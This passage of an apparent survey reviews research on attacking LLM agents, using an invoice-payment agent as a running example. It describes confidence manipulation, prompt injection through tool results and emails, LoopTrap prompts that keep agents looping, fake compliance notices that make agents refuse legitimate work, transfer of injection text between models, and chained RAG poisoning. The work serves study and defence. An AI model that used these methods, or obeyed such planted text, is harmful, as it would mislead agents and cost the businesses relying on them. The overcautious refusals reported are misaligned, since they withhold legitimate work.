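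The attacks mainly targeted Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which answered questions about medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. The researchers measured stated confidence in four ways: asking for it directly, asking after step-by-step reasoning, asking for a score for every step, and averaging over several samples. Replacing influential words in the question with synonyms lowered average confidence by 5.8 points, and random word changes lowered it by 7.6. Most questions were unaffected, but where confidence fell, it fell by about 18 points.

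The largest effect came from trigger words, which cut Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points in one of 24 combinations of model, dataset and way of asking. The average drops were much smaller.

| Text added to the system prompt | Llama-3-8B: average drop | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: average drop | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 points | 45.2% | 0.8 points | 5.9% |
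| Optimised trigger words | 10.3 points | 55.9% | 1.6 points | 6.9% |
| Optimised natural sentence | 3.4 points | 7.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% |

The first row is a control in which the researchers added random words. This alone made Llama-3-8B change nearly half of its right answers, so most of the changed answers did not depend on the search for an attack.

Obadinma and Zhu also report that some attacks changed up to 100% of the answers that were originally right. In one such case, the attack added typos to questions about common misconceptions, which Llama-3-8B answered using step-by-step reasoning. The published percentages imply that the model originally got only 7 of the 200 questions right, far fewer than it would have got by guessing, so the 100% refers to only seven answers.

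The defences mostly failed. Paraphrasing the prompt and randomly changing its characters both altered the model's confidence even without an attack. The random changes did so on at least 71.5% of clean prompts. Two filters, including one that looks for improbable text, let most of the attacked prompts through.

This study is only indirect evidence for the invoice agent. Its attacks lower confidence, and they were tested on question answering without tools. The attacker edits the question, the system prompt or the worked example, and someone who can only send an email controls none of these. The models are also old. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which date from 2024, average confidence fell by 4 to 7 points.

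Obadinma and Zhu also found that stated confidence barely follows accuracy even when nobody is attacking the confidence itself. They gave GPT-3.5 film-review sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%, while its confidence fell by less than 5 points. When they deleted the most important words of a question one by one, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even with most of the question gone. An attacker who changes the agent's conclusion may therefore not need to manipulate its confidence separately.

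### Wrong choices with high scores

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how a false claim on a page affects both the choices and the confidence of fast decision models. These models receive a situation and a list of possible actions, and return a probability for each action without writing any reasoning. Some browser agents use them to choose each click. The four models they tested were two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1.

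Each of the 1,440 tasks was a single frozen web page with a few figures, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons, one of which was correct. The user asked for something the model could work out from the figures, such as which of two numbers was larger. The researchers made three versions of each page, changing only the comment, which was neutral, presented a false result as already verified, or misstated what the figures meant. The third kind of comment works much like a false rule, because the figures are true but the comment changes how the model reads them.

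Confidence here means the highest probability the model returned for any action, not a confidence score it wrote out or a token probability from ordinary text.

| Model | Neutral comment: accuracy | Confidence | False result: accuracy | Confidence | False meaning: accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% | 93% | 37% | 83% | 37% | 76% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% | 95% | 80% | 86% | 27% | 80% |
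| Luna Decisions | 79% | 77% | 34% | 79% | 45% | 55% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% | 90% | 43% | 89% | 40% | 79% |

On the neutral pages, the models were very well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 2.6%. Under attack, the error rose to about 36% for both kinds of false comment. But average confidence rose in only one of the eight attacked conditions, by less than 3 points. In the other seven it fell, but by much less than accuracy did.

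The attack made the models much more confident in particular wrong actions, though not more confident overall. On the tasks that a model got right with the neutral page, it had given the right action the highest probability, so no wrong action can have had more than 50%. With the false comment, the model chose a wrong action at 80% confidence or higher on 8% to 50% of these tasks, depending on the model and the comment. This is the kind of inflation to worry about for the invoice agent, because the fraudster cares only about how sure the agent is of one account number.

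A stricter threshold did not help as one might expect. The payoffs from the gate example can be applied to the counts for Jev 1.13 at a threshold of 0.95:

| Comment | Actions let through | Wrong actions among them | Average value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,091 | 2 | +0.98 |
| False result | 484 | 464 | −8.6 |
| False meaning | 350 | 317 | −8.1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 increased the share of wrong actions among those let through, from 75% to 96% with the false result and from 84% to 91% with the false meaning. The attack usually lowered a model's confidence even when it still chose correctly, so the stricter threshold blocked many of the remaining correct actions. It also reduced the total number of wrong clicks, from 696 to 464 with the false result, so a strict threshold is still better than a loose one.

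Models accepted the comment with a false result more often when the sum was hard to do in one step. The comment with a false meaning worked better on easy sums, which the models calculated correctly from the wrong starting point. Telling the models to weigh the comment cautiously against the original figures made the false result less effective on all four models, but made the false meaning more effective on three.

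These models are not ReAct agents because they write no thoughts, and the lack of written reasoning seems to make a large difference. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base, on 96 attacked pages. Luna Decisions got 29% right, while the chat model got 83% right after an average of about 30 tokens of reasoning. The chat model still got 54% right with its reasoning switched off, so some of the gain came from the change of interface.

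The experiments measured only the chat model's choices, so it is unclear how confident the model was when it was wrong. The tasks also suit reasoning unusually well, because the model was given everything it needed to tell that the comment was false. The invoice agent can't work out from an email whether Harrow Print has changed banks, however long it reasons, so it has to look that up.

### Hijacked agents that were less certain

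The best measurements from live tool loops are evidence against confidence inflation. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models, with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They planted four types of malicious instruction in the tool results, for 576 scenarios per model. The instructions succeeded in 82–100% of scenarios. In at least 89% of the successful attacks on each model, the agent carried out the instruction at its next step.

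The researchers compared the token probabilities in hijacked runs with those in runs where the agent kept to its task. They also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The two groups began about equally certain, but the hijacked agents became less certain as the runs went on, and their certainty varied more.

This comparison is weaker than the one in *Too Fast to Doubt?* because the agents were not making the same decision. Hijacked runs are longer and contain different actions, which could explain some of the extra uncertainty. The uncertainty was also not large in absolute terms. The average log probabilities in hijacked runs correspond to a typical probability of 81% to 95% per token, depending on the model, so a fixed threshold might not flag these runs.

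The agents' thoughts showed little of this doubt. Zhu and colleagues searched them for words of suspicion or refusal and found such words in only 4–9% of successful attacks. A keyword search will miss some phrasings, but the gap suggests that an agent can sound confident while its token probabilities indicate uncertainty. A gate that relied on the wording would then let the action through. The study did not ask the agents to state their confidence, so it does not show whether a stated number would have matched the wording or the probabilities.

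### Confidence that is too high before any attack

An attacker has little need to raise a model's stated confidence when it is already too high. Mason and Anand asked four small open models from different families 200 questions and had them report how confident they were. Half the questions had known answers, and the rest had none because they concerned things such as invented people, fictional diseases and future events, so the right response was to decline.

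The researchers used AUC to measure how well confidence separated good answers from fabrications. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which means their confidence was usually higher for fabrications than for good answers. A gate that accepted high-confidence answers would have done better by accepting low-confidence ones instead.

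Token entropy did better, with an AUC of 0.757 when the researchers treated high entropy as a warning sign. But it failed on citations, where the models invented references more fluently than they recalled real ones. The paper's explanation is inconsistent because one passage describes fabrications in general as low in entropy, which would make the detector fail everywhere. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions were designed to provoke fabrication, so the citation result may not hold for larger models or ordinary work. The study also had no attacker, but the finding is relevant because a planted reference to, say, a bank's confirmation letter could lead the agent to fill in details it cannot check.

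Agents show a milder version of the problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had finished a task to estimate the probability that they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated 77% when its true success rate was 22%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the effect depends on the type of tool, and that tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. This matters for ReAct agents because their design assumes that looking things up makes their conclusions more reliable. If search results in general tend to make an agent overconfident, a planted one probably does too, though neither paper tested this.

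### How strong the case for inflation is

The clearest example of text raising a model's stated confidence comes from an appendix to Obadinma and Zhu's study. They added short phrases about confidence to the user's question. When GPT-3.5 scored each step of its answer, a phrase claiming complete certainty raised its average confidence from about 69% to 97%. The phrase changed 16% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones, so most answers stayed the same while confidence rose. This is close to the attack in the gate example.

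However, the effect depended heavily on the set-up. When the models again scored each step, putting the phrase in the system prompt raised GPT-3.5's average confidence by only about 1 point, and putting it in the question did not raise Llama-3-8B's. Llama's confidence did rise when it gave only an overall score, by 11.6 points without reasoning first and by 7.5 points with it. When GPT-3.5 gave its confidence directly, its average was already about 95%, which left little room for an increase. A model also has reason to act on a remark about confidence when it appears in the user's own message. In an email, the same remark would be a planted instruction of the kind that newer models have learned to resist.

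False evidence is a more natural tool for an attacker. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 100 questions, pairing each with sets of three passages, and graded the tone of their wrong answers by hand from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). Wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three genuine ones. With one false passage in three, they scored 1.2 points higher for GPT-4o and 0.9 higher for Llama than with all genuine passages.

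The size of the 1.6-point rise depends on an odd baseline. The scale stops at 2, so the wrong answers given with genuine passages averaged about 0.4 at most, which means most of them were hedged. Many were probably admissions that the passages did not settle the question, because the study counted any response without the correct fact as wrong. The study may therefore be comparing responses that declined to answer with responses that repeated a falsehood. For GPT-4o, the comparison is also based on only about 28 answers in one group and 42 in the other. The false passages were written to sound confident, and the models may have copied their tone.

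In *URAG* (2026), by contrast, false signals made most question-answering systems less certain as well as less accurate. The researchers gave the systems false reports of the model's own confidence, without changing the retrieved documents or the answer options. The paper likens this to a prompt injection that changes what the model takes itself to believe. A fraudster's email containing a false report of the invoice agent's confidence could likewise backfire by making the agent less certain.

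There is good evidence that planted text can make fast decision models choose wrongly with high confidence, and the same probably happens to some agents that reason. There is only weak evidence that planted text raises an agent's stated confidence without changing its conclusion or accuracy. None of these experiments asked a ReAct agent for its confidence in the same decision with and without a planted tool result. This test would be easy to run on the invoice agent. The tester would show it the same changed account number with and without a supporting note, and record its choice and stated confidence each time. The test would also need honest invoices from suppliers that really had changed banks. A supporting note should raise the agent's confidence on those invoices, because an agent that never responded to evidence could not do the job, even though it would be safe from this attack.

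## Misleading the agent about when to stop, continue or refuse

The model decides when to end a run, so an attacker can also target that decision. Planted text can keep the agent working after it has its answer, get it to stop before it has done the work, or persuade it to refuse. A fraudster would want the invoice agent to cut its checks short, while a competitor of Harrow Print might want it never to pay Harrow Print.

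### Keeping the agent busy

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that keep an agent running longer than normal, which the researchers call termination poisoning. The attacker can change one thing the agent will read, such as a web page, and knows roughly what kind of task the agent does. The attacker can't see the agent's instructions or internal state, or change that text after the run starts. The goal is to waste computing time and money without changing the answer. If the agent normally takes $T$ steps and takes $T'$ under attack, the attack succeeds when $T' > \alpha T$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 2, so a successful attack more than doubles the number of steps.

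Ten templates, each giving the agent a different reason to carry on, were tested on eight models in a ReAct loop. The 60 tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of searching, reading and calculating. A simulator generated the tool results. The last column below is an average over the eight models.

| Belief the text encourages | How it does so | Steps compared with normal |
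|---|---|---|
| The work is incomplete | Sets a coverage target and reports a lower figure | 2.51× |
| | Adds one phase after another | 2.11× |
| | Reports that only a little refinement remains | 2.42× |
| Stopping now would be a mistake | Imitates a system order to verify everything | 2.56× |
| | Warns of wasting the effort so far | 2.55× |
| | Claims that experts check more sources | 2.23× |
| The task has more parts than it seemed | Asks for checks on the checks | 2.12× |
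| | Makes each part depend on another, in a circle | 1.99× |
| More work will earn approval | Praises progress and encourages more | 2.71× |
| | Awards a score with room for improvement | 2.24× |

Xu and colleagues report no control with harmless text of the same length. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ran slightly quicker than normal with three of the templates, so extra text alone probably doesn't lengthen runs much.

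The effect also depended on the type of task. The imitation system order multiplied steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics, where an agent can more easily tell that it has finished. The invoice agent can tell that it has finished once the bank confirms a payment, but before that it has to decide how much checking is enough. That decision is much vaguer, which makes it a better target.

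### Text written for one agent and one task

The LoopTrap program itself writes a new text for each agent and task. It first asks the agent four trivial questions, each with and without a planted demand for more work, and turns the results into a profile of four scores. If the agent takes $T_{\text{clean}}$ steps without the demand and $T_{\text{inject}}$ with it, the score is

$$s = \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{inject}} / T_{\text{clean}}}{5},\; 1\right)$$

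GPT-4o took two steps to name the largest ocean, and eight when the planted text told it to verify its own verification, for a score of 0.8. A helper model then writes three candidate texts suited to the profile and the task, and picks one to try. If the attempt fails, the helper reads the record of the run and revises the text.

| Model | Steps with templates | Steps with LoopTrap | LoopTrap success rate | Most common approach in successful LoopTrap attacks |
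|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | 3.87× | 98.3% | Coverage target |
| Grok-4 | 3.36× | 4.07× | 90.0% | Checks on the checks |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× | 96.7% | Coverage target |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× | 76.7% | Checks on the checks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× | 81.7% | Score to improve |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× | 88.3% | Coverage target |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× | 86.7% | Imitation system order |
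| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× | 71.8% | Imitation system order |
| Mean | 2.33× | 3.57× | 86.3% | |

A model's resistance to the templates was a poor predictor of its resistance to LoopTrap. Gemini-3-Pro was among the models least affected by the templates, but LoopTrap lengthened its runs more than any other model's. On average across the models, LoopTrap multiplied token use by 3.93, and token use largely determines the cost of a run. The largest increase in steps was 25-fold.

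The 86.3% success rate counts a task as a success if any attempt worked in 20 rounds of up to three attempts each, although LoopTrap had already reached 79% after five rounds. Someone who emails a company's invoice agent may get only one try. Between attempts, the helper also read the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker in the threat model can't do during a real run, so the attacker would need a similar agent to practise on.

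The profiles also helped less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. Without profiling, LoopTrap still succeeded on 81.8% of tasks and made agents take 2.95 times the normal number of steps. On GLM-5, it succeeded more often without profiling than with it. GPT-4o's profile marked endless checking as its main weakness, yet the two approaches that exploit this made up only 9% of the successful attacks on it. Models clearly differ in which text keeps them going, but their responses to four trivial questions don't seem to predict this reliably.

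The agents in Xu and colleagues' detailed examples finished with the same answers as before, although the paper describes "unbounded" loops. In one example, GPT-4o had to find which two ASEAN countries have capitals furthest apart, which normally took six steps. A template raised this to seven, and a LoopTrap text that divided the job into phases raised it to 24. The agent used most of the extra steps to search various websites for a table of distances, which the simulated pages never supplied. A real page with the table might have ended the search much sooner.

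A step cap is the obvious safeguard, though *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that such limits may be missing, disabled or applied to only part of a loop. A working cap limits spending but can still leave the task unfinished. Giving the agent an acceptable way out may help more. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repairs they could not finish without outside help. The agents used up their whole budget in 34.0% of runs, but in only 6.7% when they had a tool for handing the problem to someone else. No attacker was involved, so these agents were inclined to keep going even without outside pressure.

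### Finishing too soon

The evidence is weaker for the opposite attack, in which an agent is made to stop too early. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that an agent's plan is usually just text in its context, which nothing forces it to follow. An attacker could therefore plant a signal that makes the agent treat the remaining steps as done. The paper reports finding this pattern in 56 recorded runs (38.1%), but its example shows no sign of an attacker. In that example, a search fails, the agent guesses that a compound is diamond, and it answers without carrying out steps 2 to 6 of its plan.

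This shows that agents skip steps, but it doesn't show that attackers can make them do so. Choi and colleagues' forged tool calls are better evidence that attackers can, because the agent skipped a real check after reading a fake record of having done it.

### A false warning that stops legitimate work

Even without an attacker, agents tend to act when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that gives the agent good reason to refuse or ask a question. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the run, the agent had read that reason in a tool result and carried on.

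*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested an obvious response, telling agents to be more careful, in cases where the reason to stop was fake. It used the AgentAbstain pairs about conflicting evidence and newly discovered risks. Of these 63 pairs, 51 had a text field that could carry a planted notice to the agent. The notice claimed that a compliance hold prohibited any action on the item. The official records showed no reason to stop, so the agent should have completed the task.

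Xiao compared each agent's usual instructions with a version that added a warning about irreversible harm and told the agent to stop at any sign of risk. The main measure is the share of all 51 pairs in which the agent completed the task without the notice but failed with it. The last two columns below give the same failures as a share of the tasks the agent completed without the notice.

| Model | Share of all pairs, usual instructions | Share of all pairs, cautious | Share of completed tasks, usual instructions | Share of completed tasks, cautious |
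|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 10% | 90% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 22% | 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 31% | 58% |

The smaller rise for gpt-5.4 is partly an artefact of the measure. The cautious instructions cut the share of tasks it completed without the notice from 88% to 71%, which left fewer tasks that the notice could make it fail. Some of its failures may also be due to chance, since each task ran only once per condition. If it failed tasks at random at the rate seen without the notice, about a fifth of pairs (0.71 × 0.29) would count as induced refusals under the cautious instructions even if the notice had no effect. This can't explain the result for gemini-3-flash, which completed 96% of tasks without the notice under both sets of instructions.

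In one run, deepseek-v4-pro detected that the planted notice contradicted the file's official status, which was approved with no restrictions. It still treated the notice as authoritative and stopped. The notice's text included a statement that it was unverified and came from an unauthenticated source. A real attacker would leave that statement out, so these rates may understate the danger.

However, the cautious instructions required the agents to stop if they found any warning, hold or compliance notice, and included nothing about checking who wrote it, so an agent that stopped was following its instructions. The developer had in effect let anyone who could write a warning halt the work. Milder instructions might do less damage.

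The wording of a warning also seems to affect whether an agent stops. Xiao described the same legal hold once with alarming language and prohibitions, and once as plain facts about a court case. On seven document tasks where the agent should have stopped, deepseek-v4-pro stopped every time for the alarming version and never for the plain one. The other two models differed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the pattern did not hold consistently on publishing tasks. Real signs of invoice fraud are often plain facts, such as an account number that doesn't match. An agent that responds mainly to alarming language could miss them and still stop for a fake warning.

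### Checking the warning before obeying it

Xiao's remedy is a set of instructions called Verify-Before-Abstain. Each record has a provenance label that indicates how far to trust its source. When a warning comes only from a low-trust source, the agent looks for support in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself. If it finds support, it stops and tells someone. Otherwise it carries on, and may mention the warning in its report.

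The figures below are the shares of tasks the agents completed despite a false warning, across 15 pairs about analysing documents and 16 about writing and publishing them.

| Tasks and instructions | deepseek-v4-pro | gpt-5.4 | gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, usual | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Documents, cautious | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Documents, verify first | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Publishing, usual | 69% | 50% | 81% |
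| Publishing, cautious | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing, verify first | 75% | 38% | 75% |

On document tasks, the models did much better with the protocol than with the cautious instructions. But the protocol replaced those instructions, so much of the gain may come from removing the advice that caused the problem. Compared with the usual instructions, the protocol helped deepseek-v4-pro by 20 points and gpt-5.4 by 6, and gemini-3-flash had no room to improve. On publishing tasks, two of the three models did worse with the protocol than with their usual instructions.

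The experiment also supplied the provenance labels, which were always accurate in the main test. A real system would have to identify who wrote each piece of text and stop outsiders from changing its label. Xiao tried forging the label on the false warning, but on document tasks this hardly changed how often agents stopped, apparently because they checked the official record. However, the notice still included a statement that it was unverified, which made the forgery easier to detect. When Xiao altered the official records too, the agents stopped in 93–100% of document tasks. Stopping was correct given the altered records, so the protocol can't protect against an attacker who can edit them.

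Carrying on is also dangerous when a warning from a low-trust source is true. In a separate test, files contained invented health and identity records, labelled as test values, with an unverified note saying they were confidential. On publishing tasks, the three models together leaked the data in 9 of 21 cases with their usual instructions and 6 of 21 with the protocol, though gpt-5.4 went from two leaks to three. On document tasks, deepseek-v4-pro went from no leaks in seven cases to one. These numbers are too small to show whether the protocol makes leaks more or less common, but it doesn't prevent them. Xiao gives no leak counts for the cautious instructions, so the study measures the downside of caution but not whether it prevents leaks.

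### More caution without better judgement

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates how well an agent tells two situations apart from how readily it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to the decision to use a tool. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which the agent acts when it should, $FA$ the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

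$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is higher when the agent distinguishes the two kinds of case better, and zero when it can't distinguish them. The criterion $c$ is higher when the agent is more reluctant to act. Dong and colleagues trained open models to act more readily without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant and fell for those that had been too ready to act. They tested single decisions, not live tool loops.

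In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave live coding agents bug reports about code that was either already fully fixed and should be left alone, or only partly fixed and still needed work. One set of instructions contained only the bug report. The other told the agent to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or leave the code alone. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to their results.

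| Agent and instructions | Edited partly fixed code | Edited fully fixed code | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 29.3% | 35.0% | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Sonnet 4.6, reproduce first | 18.7% | 19.5% | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 22.7% | 39.5% | −0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reproduce first | 6.4% | 11.5% | −0.32 | 1.36 |

The new instructions made both agents much more reluctant to edit, but the agents still could not tell fixed code from code that needed more work, and they edited the fixed code more often. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the values of $d'$ are approximate. The new instructions did no harm on bugs that nobody had tried to fix, but they did on code that looked finished and wasn't, which is the kind of false appearance an attacker would try to create.

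*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports much the same result for refusals in single-turn chat. All 13 models tested refused more readily when the system prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. Changing the prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on how well the models told harmful requests from harmless ones. The three most capable models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is less certain for them.

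A company might still want a more cautious invoice agent, since in the earlier confidence-gate example a wrong payment cost far more than a delayed one. But whether the extra caution is worthwhile also depends on how often each mistake happens, and an attacker can choose which mistake to cause. More caution helps against the fraudster but makes the agent an easier target for the competitor. A reflector that blocks any thought expressing doubt would have the same weakness.

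Checking each warning avoids a fixed shift in either direction because the outcome depends on what the check finds, but it takes extra steps. An email with dozens of plausible warnings could make the invoice agent look up one record after another, as LoopTrap's demands for verification do. Xiao's tests used a single planted notice, so they don't show how an agent following the protocol would handle many.

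## Why these attacks need only black-box access

An attacker with black-box access can supply text to an agent and at most see its outputs. Someone who emails a false invoice, for example, usually knows little about the agent that will read it. They can't see its instructions or thoughts, and they may find out only later whether the payment went through. Several of the attacks described so far need only this access. Others worked because researchers could watch the agent and try again, though papers don't always make this clear.

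### Four levels of access

An attacker with the least access can plant text but never sees the agent. With more access, the attacker also sees final outputs, such as an answer or a completed payment. At the next level, the attacker sees the agent's reasoning, search queries or stated confidence. An attacker with still more access sees token probabilities, which some services return. An attacker with the most access has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the planted text affects the next token.

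An attack that requires a full view of an agent can be developed on a substitute, without any view of the target agent. For example, a fraudster who can't observe a company's invoice agent can build a similar one, study it closely to develop a malicious email, and send that email to the company's agent.

The label "black-box" often hides these differences. The introduction to *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sees only final outputs, but the attack reads the target's reasoning and the list of documents it retrieved. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind agent data injection) lets the attacker read search queries and reasoning steps that some services display. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker, but its main results are for an attacker who can see the agent's latest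 tool call. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses only the model's answers and its stated confidence.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request first | Nothing | One |
| Criteria Attack | Nothing; a helper model finds the false rule | One |
| Forged tool records | Nothing, but must know the data format | One |
| CoT Forgery | A few samples of the model's reasoning, beforehand | One |
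| KidnapRAG | Search queries and reasoning from an earlier run | One |
| AdapTools | Reasoning of practice agents, then the victim's latest tool call | Up to five per practice case, then one |
| AdversarialCoT | Reasoning, answer and retrieved documents | One, plus up to three revisions |
| LoopTrap | Reasoning and actions in earlier attempts | Up to 60 |
| Confidence Elicitation | Answers and stated confidence | 11–43 queries per success, on average |
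| Trigger words that lower confidence | Stated confidence | About 36,000 calls, then reusable |
| UDora | Weights or token probabilities | Up to 500 rounds of search |
| JailAgent | The agent's memory store, but not its model | A search on a substitute model |

In each of these attacks, the attacker either prepares the text in advance and needs no feedback, or revises it and wants more feedback than the final answer gives.

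### The format and the style are easy to learn

An attacker who has never seen the invoice agent can guess a lot about it because the ReAct cycle and some message formats are public. Ye and colleagues needed only one set of samples to forge reasoning for most of their targets.

Song and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models often work in three phases: they set up the problem, go through the evidence piece by piece, and combine it into a conclusion. An attacker can write a false argument that follows these phases without knowing the target model's exact phrasing. Before any revision, a single document written this way led models to give the attacker's answer on 21–47% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

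Agents also give fairly predictable reasons for refusing. *AdapTools* examined the reasoning from failed injections and found that agents often rejected the planted request as a security risk, a distraction or something unrelated to the user's task. An attacker can prepare for these objections. For the invoice agent, a request to pay a supplier is hard to dismiss as unrelated.

### Text written for one model often works on another

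Attack strings tuned to one model's weights transfer poorly to other models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a search for token strings that made Qwen3-4B follow injected instructions. Strings tuned for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, and strings meant to work across tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time. These rates fell to 24.7% and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, to 1.9% and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to below 2% for both kinds of string on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop is large, although the transfer test used only 20 pairs of tasks.

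Readable text seems to transfer better, probably because it exploits tendencies that many models share. In Korgul and colleagues' tests of web agents, planted messages that got GPT-5 to click also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Messages that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model, transferred only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop messages against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

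Some of that asymmetry arises because GPT-5 clicked in only 13% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1 clicked in 43%. Of the messages that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but these shared successes make up about 11.5% of all runs and therefore only about 27% of DeepSeek-R1's total. The better evidence for transfer is that DeepSeek-R1 clicked about twice as often on messages that had worked on GPT-5 as on messages in general.

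*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) grouped successful entries from a public competition by similarity. The largest group contained 63 minor variations of one template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these entries worked on nine models and 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested.

A model trained to write injections against one target can also succeed against others, and for current models this may matter more than the transfer of any fixed text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack one leading model, and reports strong transfer to others. The trained attacker exposed weaknesses in GPT-6 Luna without further training. Even a low success rate on a new target is useful, because the attacker can continue training from there. This approach needs a great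 many attempts against the first target but few against the eventual victim.

### Stated confidence can guide a search

An attacker who can see how the target agent responds can improve the attack text by trial and error. Most small changes to the text leave the agent's final answer the same, so the answer rarely shows whether a change helped. The agent's stated confidence can show this before the answer changes.

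Formento and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models. In single-turn classification tasks without tools, the models judged whether film reviews were positive, sorted news articles by topic, and answered yes-or-no questions. The attack replaces up to five words of the input with synonyms and limits how far the meaning can shift.

After each replacement, the researchers ask the model for several guesses and a rating of its confidence in each, from lowest to highest. They add up the ratings to get a score $\alpha_c$ for each possible label $c$, and estimate the model's probability for that label as

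$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

If a synonym lowers this figure for the current label, the attack keeps the synonym and moves to the next word. It stops when the model changes its answer. The table compares this attack with SSPAttack, an earlier method that uses only the model's answers. Success is the share of correctly classified items for which the attack changed the model's answer.

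| Model and task | Using confidence: success | Queries per success | Using answers only: success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 19.7% | 26 | 9.7% | 83 |
| Llama, news topics | 30.7% | 42 | 26.7% | 153 |
| Llama, yes-or-no | 45.7% | 11 | 29.7% | 20 |
| Mistral, film reviews | 17.9% | 25 | 14.1% | 73 |
| Mistral, news topics | 38.3% | 43 | 20.0% | 159 |
| Mistral, yes-or-no | 39.3% | 11 | 31.0% | 21 |

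The saving in queries is smaller than it looks because these counts leave out failed attempts. A fairer measure is queries per success, calculated by dividing the average number of queries over all attempts by the success rate. On film reviews, attacks on Llama needed about 110 queries per success with confidence and 114 without it, while attacks on Mistral needed 130 with it and 94 without. On the other two tasks, using confidence reduced queries per success by 14–36%. Overall, it improved the success rate more consistently than it saved queries.

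The attack also doesn't seem to need well-calibrated confidence. It succeeded most often on the yes-or-no questions, where confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of about 0.65, versus more than 0.95 on film reviews). The models got only about 60% of those questions right to begin with, so many of their answers were probably easy to change.

Nobody has run this search on an agent's tool results, but in principle, showing outsiders a confidence score would help them attack the gate that uses it. Other visible signals can help in the same way, such as the number of steps in LoopTrap's earlier attempts.

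### Poisoned documents

Some agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If outsiders can add documents to the collection, they can attack the agent without contacting it.

KidnapRAG targets agents that search several times before answering. Such agents often recover from one bad document by searching again, so the attack uses a chain of documents. The first matches one of the agent's likely searches, claims that the question is based on an error, and suggests a different search on an invented topic that only the attacker's documents mention. Those documents lead the agent through further searches to a last document, which tells it what to answer.

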